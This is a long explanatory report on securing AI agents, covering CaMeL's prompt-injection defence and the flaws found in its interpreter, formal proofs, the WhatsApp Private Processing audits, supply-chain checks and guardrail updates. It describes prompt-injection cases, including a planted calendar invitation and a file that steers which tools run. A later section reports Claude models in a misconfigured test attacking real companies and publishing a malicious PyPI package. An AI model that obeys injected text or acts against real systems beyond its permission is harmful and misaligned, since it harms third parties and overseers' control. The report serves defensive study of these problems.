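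The 77% is the share of tasks completed with CaMeL, not the share of attacks it stopped. The defence lowered task completion by seven percentage points, and the size of that drop depends heavily on the model and the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks off and on. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack and then added the injected instructions. Some attacked runs did not complete, and the table leaves them out.

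| Model and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Garby and colleagues put the margin of error on the 18 of 48 at 27 percentage points either way. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. But a separate test broadly supports their result. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and their counts imply that it completed 49 (51%).

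On the banking tasks, the policies reduced completed work by almost half and stopped very few attacks, because few would have succeeded even without the policies. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. An agent asked to summarise recent payments, for example, has no reason to write a line that sends money. The dual-LLM pattern defeats most of these attacks without any labels. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, so these results understate what the policies would add against an attacker who designs around the defence.

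One of the successful attacks shows how the pattern can fail. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents decided which branch ran, so the attacker could choose the tools without changing the program.

### What a review of the interpreter found

Google's repository for CaMeL is meant only to reproduce the paper's results, according to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a summary of the repository and its README. Google warns that the interpreter may contain bugs and may not be fully secure. The company doesn't plan to maintain the code or fix bugs, and the project isn't eligible for its rewards for reporting vulnerabilities.

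These warnings are consistent with the paper, because its security argument is about the design. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove that its tracking catches every flow of information, and that its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The precise rules for labels therefore exist only in the interpreter's Python code, in which Garby and colleagues found several faults.

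One concerns assignments that do not happen. The following program, a version of an example from the 1970s, should not be able to reveal whether a secret bank balance is above a threshold:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

The interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret, but it does not mark variables in a branch the program skips.

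| | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| After the first `if` | `tmp` is `False` and secret | `tmp` is `True` and public |
| After the second `if` | Branch skipped; `rich` is `True` and public | Branch runs; `rich` is `False` and public |
| Third `if` | Email goes out | No email |

In both cases `rich` ends up public, so the policy allows the email even though it reveals the secret. To exploit this, an attacker would need a program of this shape, and under CaMeL's assumptions the attacker doesn't write the program. The example therefore disproves a general claim about the interpreter but doesn't give outsiders a ready-made attack.

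The leak gets worse when a program can repeat it. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels and requests a new program after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Fourteen such attempts would be enough to learn a four-digit PIN, since a PIN has 10,000 possible values and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$.

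Garby and colleagues also report that inserting an untrusted value into a string can make it trusted. This fault matters most in ordinary programs, since building strings is one of the most common things programs do. A line such as `recipient = f"{name}@example.com"` could remove the label that the email policy depends on.

Such a line needs no malicious author, so this fault may matter more in practice than the other two.

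Other researchers have built on the same code. Nikolaou and colleagues extended a copy of the repository without changing its core, so their system probably inherits any unrepaired faults. *CapLite* (2026) runs the original interpreter and policies as a baseline, with one small language model in both roles. *ToolFence* (2026) also adapts the official code and finds CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences. Research code is meant for comparisons like these. Microsoft's *Dromedary*, a separate replication, carries a warning that many parts are not yet implemented and that it should not be used in production.

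### The parts an operator has to trust

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that has to work correctly for a security property to hold. For an agent that uses CaMeL's design, it includes more than the interpreter:

| Trusted part | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | It contains no text from an attacker | The user pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email |
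| Privileged model | Its program does what the user asked | It fetches the wrong document, with no attacker involved |
| Interpreter | Every value keeps the right labels | A label disappears when the program builds a string |
| Labels on tool outputs | Untrusted data starts with an untrusted label | A developer labels a whole calendar as trusted |
| Policies | They forbid every harmful call | Nobody writes a policy for a new tool |
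| Tools | Each does only what its description states | A "read-only" database tool can delete tables |
| Host | Only the interpreter can call the tools | Another program on the machine has the same email password |
| Person who approves exceptions | They check each request | They click "yes" out of habit |

The calendar example shows how one wrong label defeats a correct design. Suppose a developer marks everything from the calendar tool as trusted because the calendar belongs to the user. A stranger then sends an invitation titled "Budget review with Bob", with a false address for Bob in the description. The user asks the agent to send Bob the budget, using the address in the invitation. The quarantined model extracts the false address, the interpreter correctly passes on the "trusted" label, and the policy correctly allows a trusted recipient, so the agent sends the budget to the stranger.

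In the assurance case for the gateway, a proof about the interpreter would support the claim that the tools execute only calls the policy permits ($E \subseteq P$). The argument's other claim, that the policy permits only what the user authorised ($P \subseteq A$), fails because of the wrong label.

A careful developer would label each calendar entry by its author, but the author is unknown until the agent reads the entry. Nikolaou and colleagues met this problem when they tried to work out labels before a program runs. They could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 24 of AgentDojo's 46 read-only tools, but for only one tool in 14 in the office workspace, which has email, files and a calendar. Correct labelling therefore often needs its own code, which can also have bugs.

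### Checking the program before it runs

A CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, so it is poorly suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved it. The agent must also resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. It would break this second rule by failing to make a call, so no single call violates the rule.

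Their system, CaMeLoT, checks such rules before any tool runs. It converts the privileged model's program into a finite set of states, with a transition for each possible next step, and gives it to a model checker, a tool that examines every path. The rules are formulas in temporal logic. The one for tickets is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{create ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \lor \text{escalate}))$$

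where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". If a program breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path on which it does so, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the program.

A loop could run any number of times, so CaMeLoT assumes it could either continue or stop at each repetition. This keeps the number of states finite and covers every real path. However, it also adds some paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

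Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs for the security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL already had for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeLoT leaves those checks to CaMeL's interpreter, which must therefore still be trusted.

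### Machine-checked proofs of code

The interpreter stays on the list of unproved parts until somebody proves a theorem about its actual code. People make mistakes in long proofs, so they write them for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Its kernel, the part that does the checking, is small enough for experts to examine closely.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. An error in any of those could make the running system behave differently from the verified code.

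Verified software can still have defects in the parts its proof does not cover. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. They found errors in CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof did not then cover. They also found that its formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. In the proved middle stages, they found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

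Garby and colleagues did something similar for an agent. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, and proved theorems about it in the proof assistant Lean. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the code that runs.

The main theorem concerns noninterference. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets. Somebody who sees only the public results should not be able to tell the runs apart. Because a language model answers at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of the results, and it allows for runs that never finish, including those that a security check stops. To measure how far apart the two runs are, take the difference in probability for each public result, ignoring its sign, add up these differences and halve the sum. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the probabilities that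 each run does not finish, this distance $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \leq \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}$$

If both runs always finish, the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one run fails to finish 1% of the time and the other 3%, $\Delta$ is at most 0.02, although the probability of a single result can differ by up to three percentage points. The same theorem covers prompt injection if "untrusted" replaces "secret", so an attacker's text can affect only results labeled untrusted.

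The theorem also assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put checks in front of sensitive tools. The proved code does not include the network request to the model. Another theorem, which links the interpreter to the language's mathematical definition, assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities for any given conversation. Garby and colleagues simulated the bank and its tools inside the language for their experiments, and they list the connection to real outside tools as a limitation.

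The Randori agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL did with its policies off. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori is allowed to write programs that explicitly declare an untrusted value acceptable, a step called endorsement, and it had endorsed the payment details.

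Neither failure violates the theorem, which permits endorsement and guarantees only that endorsement cannot expose secrets. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but some legitimate tasks fail too. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, completed runs fell from 36 to 30. A proof about labels cannot establish whether a payment request in a file is genuine, because genuine and false requests arrive in the same way.

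### Certificates for individual actions

Developers can require a small proof for each action instead of proving a theorem about a whole agent. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes that the model only suggest an action, in a fixed format that states what must be true before and after it. Software outside the model then checks those conditions with Lean and blocks the action if they do not hold.

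Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a proof. This is convenient during development, but a finished certificate with a hidden `sorry` is like the stub that returns `True` for every signature. Koomullil therefore accepts a certificate only if Lean's kernel accepts it and the printed list of its assumptions contains no `sorry` and nothing undeclared. In his code, 17 of the 46 items he audited depend on no assumptions. The other 29 rely on Lean's standard axioms or on declared assumptions. No proof can remove some of the declared assumptions, such as a language model's judgement that two sentences mean the same thing.

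Koomullil tested the certificates for actions in a controlled file system. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar changes. He reports that it missed the 95% target he had set in advance. The proofs for the remaining third were correct, but the conditions he had written did not cover those dangers, so an unsafe action could satisfy all of them. He points out that the logs show which conditions need extending, but this helps only after somebody has recognised the action as unsafe.

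*PerMIT* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to the memory an agent keeps between sessions. Its theorems hold for any behaviour of the protected model and any attacker, provided that the deployment, inputs and starting state meet stated conditions. Some of these conditions concern the software around the model, and the researchers test a running system for violations. They describe the test results as "not certification", because a finite sample can miss rare situations.

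### Combining guarantees

Most products contain several parts with separate guarantees, and several agents may work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to another. A guarantee about the second agent then depends on how that agent labels messages from the first.

Assume-guarantee reasoning handles such dependencies by stating what each part assumes and what it guarantees. Each part's guarantee has to satisfy the next part's assumption. In CaMeL, the code that labels tool outputs would guarantee that all untrusted data carries the right label, which is what the interpreter assumes.

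Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this to agents by using three layers of checks. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver asks to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, the first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The second checks the current surroundings and finds, for instance, that a room is closed for a medical procedure. The third controls the robot's movement while it acts. They argue that no single layer can do all three jobs, because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time. The argument is persuasive for robots, but it is less clear that an email assistant, which has no movement to control, needs the third layer.

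Each guarantee in this scheme holds with some probability. If the three probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and nothing is known about how the failures are related, the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

If three guarantees each hold with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability. At 60% each, the same calculation gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. Multiplying the probabilities would give a higher figure, but this is valid only if the failures are independent or each probability already takes the earlier layers into account.

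The open problems that Bensalem and colleagues list include how to estimate these probabilities when an agent's actions depend on one another, and how to keep them valid as conditions change. An attacker makes both problems harder. If a labelling tool is right about 99% of ordinary calendar entries, an attacker who knows which entries it gets wrong will send only those.

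## Independent code audits and the security of releases

A machine-checked proof needs a mathematical description of what the code should do, and most agent software doesn't have one. Its users rely instead on outside specialists who read the code and try to break it. These auditors examine one version of the source code, but operators run packages built from it, often months later and with different settings.

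### How an audit proceeds

Suppose the developers of an agent gateway hire a security firm. The work usually goes like this:

1. The two sides agree which parts of the software the auditors will examine, what the gateway should protect, and from whom.
2. The developers name a commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, and the auditors work on that state.
3. The auditors read the code by hand and test their suspicions by running it, often with the help of fuzzers.
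4. They write up each flaw with a grade, an account of how an attacker would use it, and a recommended repair.
5. The developers repair some of the flaws and decide to live with others.
6. The auditors check the repairs and record the status of every finding.
7. If the client agrees, the firm publishes the report.

*Every part of the report does a job*, a marketing page by the security firm Trail of Bits, walks through a sample audit report. The firm prints the person-weeks of work on the cover because a short list of flaws means little if the auditors had only a few days. It rates each flaw by how much harm it could cause and how hard it is to exploit. A moderate flaw that anyone can exploit may need attention before a severe one that requires rare access.

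In the sample, the auditors reviewed version 1.3 of an invented protocol. The check of the repairs lists two flaws as fixed in version 1.3.2 and a third as still open because the client accepted the risk. Anyone who installs version 1.3 because it was audited therefore gets all three flaws.

Public reports are probably not typical, because the client decides whether to publish and has good reason to keep an embarrassing report private. Public reports on AI systems are also scarce. Trail of Bits lists only two public engagements on its AI and machine learning page, both from 2023. A recent report on WhatsApp is more informative, but the firm classes it as application security.

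### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Features such as AI summaries need a language model on Meta's servers to process the text. Meta built Private Processing to let the model do this without giving Meta access to the messages. It is a security protocol, though not an agent framework or an MCP server, and its stated protection must hold even against an attacker who works at Meta.

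The design relies on a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program so that even the machine's operator cannot read its memory. When the program starts, the hardware computes a checksum of the code, called the measurement, and signs it. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value before it sends any messages. Engineers call this remote attestation. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) also requires, among other things, that an attacker should not be able to target one user without trying to compromise the whole system.

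Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined the system before launch. They analysed the design, tested the infrastructure and reviewed code, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) gives the effort as 12 weeks and lists 28 findings, of which 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them, including these four high-severity ones:

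| What the phone relied on | What was wrong | What an attacker could do | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement of the code | The system loaded some settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement of the code | It left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invent devices that read the protected memory | A new bootloader that verifies the tables |
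| The firmware's security patch level | The firmware reported its own level | Run old, vulnerable firmware that claims to be current | The phone reads the level from a certificate that AMD signed |
| A valid attestation | It had no sign of when the hardware made it | Break into one machine once, then impersonate the service indefinitely | Each attestation includes a random number from the current connection |

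The flaws in the first two rows have the same cause. The phone checks only the code's checksum, but the program's behaviour also depends on other data. Two machines with the same code produce the same checksum even if that data differs. A test that starts the system normally and confirms that attestation succeeds would pass despite all four flaws. Trail of Bits believes that negative tests could have caught many of the 28 issues. Such tests could also have caught the flaws in the MCP reference servers.

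Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four before launch. It chose not to fix eight, all rated low or informational, and the report's appendix gives Meta's reason for each. CyberInsider reports that Meta "addressed" all the issues, which is true only if those eight count as addressed. One high-severity finding was that outsiders could not rebuild the system's software images to check them. Trail of Bits credits Meta with progress on this but says that full reproducibility "remains challenging".

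The audit also has limits. AMD's technology does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so Meta needed extra controls over which processors to trust. None of the 28 findings concerns prompt injection, although a message could trick the model into writing a false summary even if the hardware were secure. The list of findings alone does not show whether the auditors looked for such attacks. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has separate sections on the project's targets and coverage, which readers can check before treating the absence of a finding as reassuring.

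Meta also hired NCC Group (2025), which worked mainly from the source code and also reviewed the prompt templates and the model that screens summaries. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* puts the effort at 115 person-days, nearly twice that of Trail of Bits if Trail of Bits' 12 weeks are person-weeks. NCC Group reported 21 findings. heise online's *Writing Help* adds these to Trail of Bits' 28 for a total of 49 vulnerabilities, which is correct only if no finding appears in both reports.

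The overlap between two audits can help to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the teams work independently, find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws with $c$ in common, and every flaw is equally easy to find. The estimated total is then

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{c}$$

With 21 findings from one team, 28 from the other and an overlap of 14, invented for illustration, the estimated total is 42 flaws. The teams would have found 35 different flaws, leaving about seven undiscovered. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the number left is usually larger.

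### Why "audited" needs a version and a scope

Two projects can both claim an audit even though the reviewers examined different things. Woeste (2026) lists reviews published in one quarter by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits of free software. Reviewers examined the code, tests and documentation of Requests, a Python library, and the testing, build systems and cryptography of Paramiko, another Python library. Audits can also vary in depth. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the firm Ada Logics, describe an initiative to audit 25 popular open-source AI projects, and a reader who saw the word "audited" on one project's website would not know how many days the reviewers had spent on that project.

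Even a thorough audit can become outdated with the next commit. Suppose the auditors find no fault in this part of a gateway:

```python
def authorise(call):
    return policy.permits(call.tool, call.arguments)
```

Two months later, a developer makes it faster by storing earlier decisions:

```python
def authorise(call):
    if call.tool not in cache:
        cache[call.tool] = policy.permits(call.tool, call.arguments)
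    return cache[call.tool]
```

The new version caches one decision per tool, regardless of the arguments. Once the agent has sent one permitted email to a colleague, the gateway approves every later email, including one to an attacker. The policy code has not changed, and any test that makes a single call with an empty cache still passes.

A later commit can also make an old finding more serious. Auditors might rate a debug page without a password as low severity because only programs on the same machine can reach it. If the developers later open that page to the network, the report will still show the low rating even though the reason for it no longer holds. Meta's reasons for leaving eight issues open may also depend on the design. The paper that describes that design, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), has a revision dated 16 March 2026, nearly seven months after the date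 on the audit report. A reader who relies on the audit should check whether the revision affects any of those reasons.

A developer could write, "In August 2025, firm F spent 12 person-weeks on commit 4e1b07c of gateway G, excluding the web console, and confirmed the repairs in release 2.3.1." The firm can later review only what has changed since that commit, which takes much less time than a new audit.

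### What audits, penetration tests and red-team exercises examine

Buyers often treat these three as interchangeable, although each examines something different. For a company that runs the mail assistant behind a gateway, they might turn out as follows:

| Exercise | What it examines | A flaw it could find | A flaw it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The design and source code at one commit | A rarely used function that lacks a permission check | An operator has switched the permission check off |
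| Penetration test | A running system with its settings, within an agreed scope | The administration page still has its default password | A flaw that appears only after an unusual sequence of calls |
| Red-team exercise | Whether an attacker can reach a goal, such as stealing the payroll file, before the staff stop them | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends | Any flaw that the team did not need for its goal |

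AI companies often use "red-teaming" narrowly, to mean attempts to make a model misbehave. The meaning of "audit" also varies. Trail of Bits uses it for its work on Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant, in which the firm combined threat modelling with adversarial testing. It found four prompt injection techniques that could steal private data from a user's Gmail account. Attacking a model with prompts can show how it responds to a fake security check on a web page, which reading source code cannot establish, but it would not have revealed that WhatsApp's attestations could be reused. A gateway whose decisions depend on both code and a model therefore needs both a code review and adversarial testing of the model.

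### From the reviewed source to the installed package

An attacker who steals a maintainer's password for a package registry can upload a malicious release without changing the audited code in the public repository. A digital signature on the release shows that the key's holder approved the file, but not which source code it was built from.

Build provenance supplies that link. It is a record of the commit, the instructions and the build service that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades builds by how hard it is to forge this record:

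| SLSA build level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody can trace the package to its source |
| 1 | A provenance record | Anyone can write a false one |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Someone who controls the build steps may be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps the key away from the build steps | The source code itself contains the flaw |

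A package at level 3 can still contain the stub `verify`, which accepts every signature. The provenance record shows only that the stub came unaltered from the repository. Users also have to check that the record lists the repository they expect, because a malicious copy of a project can have genuine provenance.

Reproducible builds offer a stronger check because two people who build the same commit separately and get identical files do not have to trust each other's build service. The auditors rated the lack of reproducibility in Private Processing as high severity for this reason. A phone can confirm that a measurement matches the published number, but outsiders cannot tell which code produced that number unless they can rebuild the image. Meta has since added automated builds with provenance checks.

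Most programs consist largely of other people's libraries. A component list, or software bill of materials, records the name and version of each, so an operator can quickly check whether a newly announced flaw affects the system. The WhatsApp auditors found versions of Mbed TLS and OpenSSL, two cryptographic libraries, with known vulnerabilities. Automatically comparing a component list with the CVE catalogue can catch such versions, but it misses flaws that have no CVE number. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, by Safety, a company that sells tools for this purpose, reports that 12% of advisories never receive a CVE number and that these cluster in AI software. For an agent, the list should also name the model, its version and the connected MCP servers, since any of them can change the agent's behaviour.

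### Vulnerability reports and patches

A researcher who finds a flaw needs a private way to report it, because attackers can read a public bug tracker as soon as maintainers can. The project should state how quickly it will respond to reports of serious flaws and fix them, and name the people who can publish a release. The deadline for a fix should be the day users can install it, because maintainers can fix the repository while the package registry still distributes the vulnerable version, as happened with the Postgres server.

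These promises are becoming harder to keep. Woeste describes maintainers who already lacked support and now face a growing number of flaws found by AI tools. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such tools are now good enough to help overstretched projects analyse flaws and plan repairs. Someone still has to decide which reports are real. A volunteer who can meet a seven-day deadline with five reports a month may miss it with fifty, so a buyer should check how a project has handled recent reports as well as its written policy.

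### Updating a defence without disrupting its users

Detectors need frequent updates because attackers keep finding ways around them, but a hasty update can block legitimate work for thousands of customers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco handles this trade-off for its commercial guardrails.

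Cisco detects attacks with signatures, which are rules that match patterns in text, and with machine-learning models. Analysts can write a signature quickly and predict its effect fairly well, but a reworded attack may escape it. The models recognise more variations but take longer to retrain, and a new version may unexpectedly block a prompt that the old one allowed. Cisco therefore releases signatures first, as temporary protection while it retrains the models.

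A new signature goes through three stages:

1. The system runs it against every prompt in Cisco's database, and analysts inspect each difference from the previous set of signatures.
2. In a staging environment, the complete guardrail processes a large collection of prompts again with the new signature included. The models have not changed, so the system reuses their stored scores.
3. Cisco releases the signature to customers gradually.

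A new model takes days or weeks. Before it affects any customer, it runs in shadow mode, in which the software records what the model would have blocked without acting on it. Suppose a customer sends a million harmless prompts a day, and the new model would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Without shadow mode, the model would block another 2,000 harmless prompts a day. In shadow mode, Cisco would see the increase in its records before the model blocked any of them.

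Measuring a false-alarm rate requires knowing which prompts are harmless. Suppose 1% of the prompts labelled "harmless" are really attacks, and the detector catches all of them. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%. Swanda and colleagues therefore consider labels unusable if their error rate exceeds the detector's required false-alarm rate.

Cisco never alters a released version. It installs each new version beside the old one and moves customers across in groups, so to roll back, it only has to return a customer's traffic to the previous version. Larger groups are more likely to include a customer affected by a fault. If a fault affects one customer in 200, a random group of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one affected customer, while a group of 600 has a 95% chance.

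Keeping old versions available also creates a security risk, because a customer who stays on one, or returns to it, is exposed to every attack that the newer version was built to stop. An old release also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker may try to force a system back to it. WhatsApp prevents this with AMD's firmware by refusing anything below a minimum patch level. An operator can likewise set the oldest version that staff may roll back to.

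Swanda and colleagues write that customer use has "validated" the platform, but they give no figures for false alarms, disruption or the time from a new attack to a new rule. Their paper is useful as a detailed procedure from a company with practical experience, but it does not show how well the procedure works.

### Configuration as part of the tested object

A single wrong setting can undo the protection even when a team audits the code, signs the release and updates it carefully. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,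 the company that provided the test environment.

The models gained access to the real systems of three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
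- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

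The prompt included the statement "No internet access", and two companies assumed it was true, but no firewall blocked access. Before the first run, a script on each test machine could have tried to reach outside addresses, which would probably have revealed the mistake within minutes. Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker check unless somebody reads nearly all of them. Only six runs were involved, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic itself lists validating every access path and live monitoring among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

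Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own conduct, and it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The Mythos 5 case does not fully fit Anthropic's description. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. Anthropic accepts that this behaviour fell short of what it wants.

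The safeguards around a model are part of the configuration too. These models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Anyone reporting a test result for "Mythos 5" therefore needs to state whether they were on.

Settings matter just as much for agents that run on a programmer's own computer. Alex Plaskett of NCC Group studied coding agents and found that their protections varied widely with the product, operating system and configuration, IT Brief Australia reports. A test of an agent on a Mac with its sandbox on is weak evidence of how secure the same agent is on Windows with the sandbox off. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the tested settings in a file under version control and preventing the software from starting if the live settings differ.

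### Logs, incident response and TRACE

After an incident, an operator has to reconstruct what the agent did. Useful logs record each tool call with its arguments, the gateway's decision, the versions of the policy and the model, and the name of anyone who approved an exception. Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and inform the people affected. Most of the delay in Anthropic's response came before anyone had examined the logs. Once Anthropic began its review, it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, identified all three incidents the next day, and informed Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations three days after that.

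An operator can alter its own logs or record only what suits it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, distinguishes an operator's logs from evidence that would convince an outsider who does not trust the operator. For example, a bank that lets a supplier's agent process customer data may want proof, beyond the supplier's word, that the agreed gateway was running with the agreed policy.

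TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for this kind of proof. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, explains that a TRACE record links the environment in which the agent ran, the software, the policies applied, the classification of the data, and the tools the agent used. The record rests on hardware attestation, as in Private Processing. TRACE takes its claim format from one existing internet standard and its roles from another. An attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party, here the bank, acts on the result. A draft standard for public ledgers makes it harder to replace a record unnoticed.

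A record can be genuine even if the action it describes is harmful. For example, an agent could email customer data to a thief under a policy that allows any address. The evidence also covers only what the hardware measures. In the WhatsApp system, an attestation could pass verification while a setting outside the measurement loaded malicious code, and TRACE uses the same family of AMD technology. Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of OPAQUE, the company that developed TRACE, says it can prove what agents "actually did". That claim is too strong unless the implementation measures everything that affects the agent and records the content of each action.

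TRACE is still young. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, introduced it in June 2026 with support from companies including AMD, Intel and Microsoft. On 25 August the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification, while the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks but, as with the Postgres server, downloads don't show how many people use it. Poireault reports early interest from developers but does not mention audits or production use. TRACE is worth trying, but buyers should not yet accept a TRACE record in place of the other checks.

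### Checks before deployment

The checks below start with the threat model because it determines what later tests should look for. For MCP systems, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) is a starting point, with almost forty threats in twelve categories. After a change to the code, model, tools, policy or settings, the operator should repeat every check that the change could affect.

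1. Write down what the system protects, from whom, and which harms it does not cover. This catches a defence against the wrong attacker, such as message signatures bought to stop prompt injection.
2. Record the exact release, commit, model version, policy and settings. Otherwise the evidence may describe a different system from the one in use.
3. Send at least one forbidden request for every security property that the developers promise. A stub that approves everything fails at once.
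4. Read the audit report itself, including its scope and open findings, and review what has changed since the audited commit. This catches risks that the developers accepted but the operator cannot, as well as flaws that arrived later.
5. Verify the package's signature and compare its provenance with the expected repository. A package that did not come from the reviewed source should fail here.
6. Compare the component list with security advisories, including those without a CVE number, to find libraries with known flaws.
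7. From inside the deployed environment, try to do what the settings should prevent, such as reaching the internet or calling a tool without going through the gateway. This catches the kind of mistake that Anthropic and Irregular made.
8. Have people who know the design attack the whole system with its real model, tools and policy. They may find attacks that no fixed collection contains.
9. Run the defence in shadow mode and then for a small group of users, which reveals false alarms before they stop everyone's work.
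10. Practise a rollback and set the oldest version that staff may restore. This catches updates that nobody can undo, and rollbacks that bring back a known vulnerability.
11. Trigger a harmless alert without warning the staff who should respond. If nobody reacts, the logs exist but nobody is watching them.
12. Name the person who will install patches, and confirm that the developers answer security reports. This catches abandoned software before the operator depends on it.

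## Security evaluation of products, and what a certificate states

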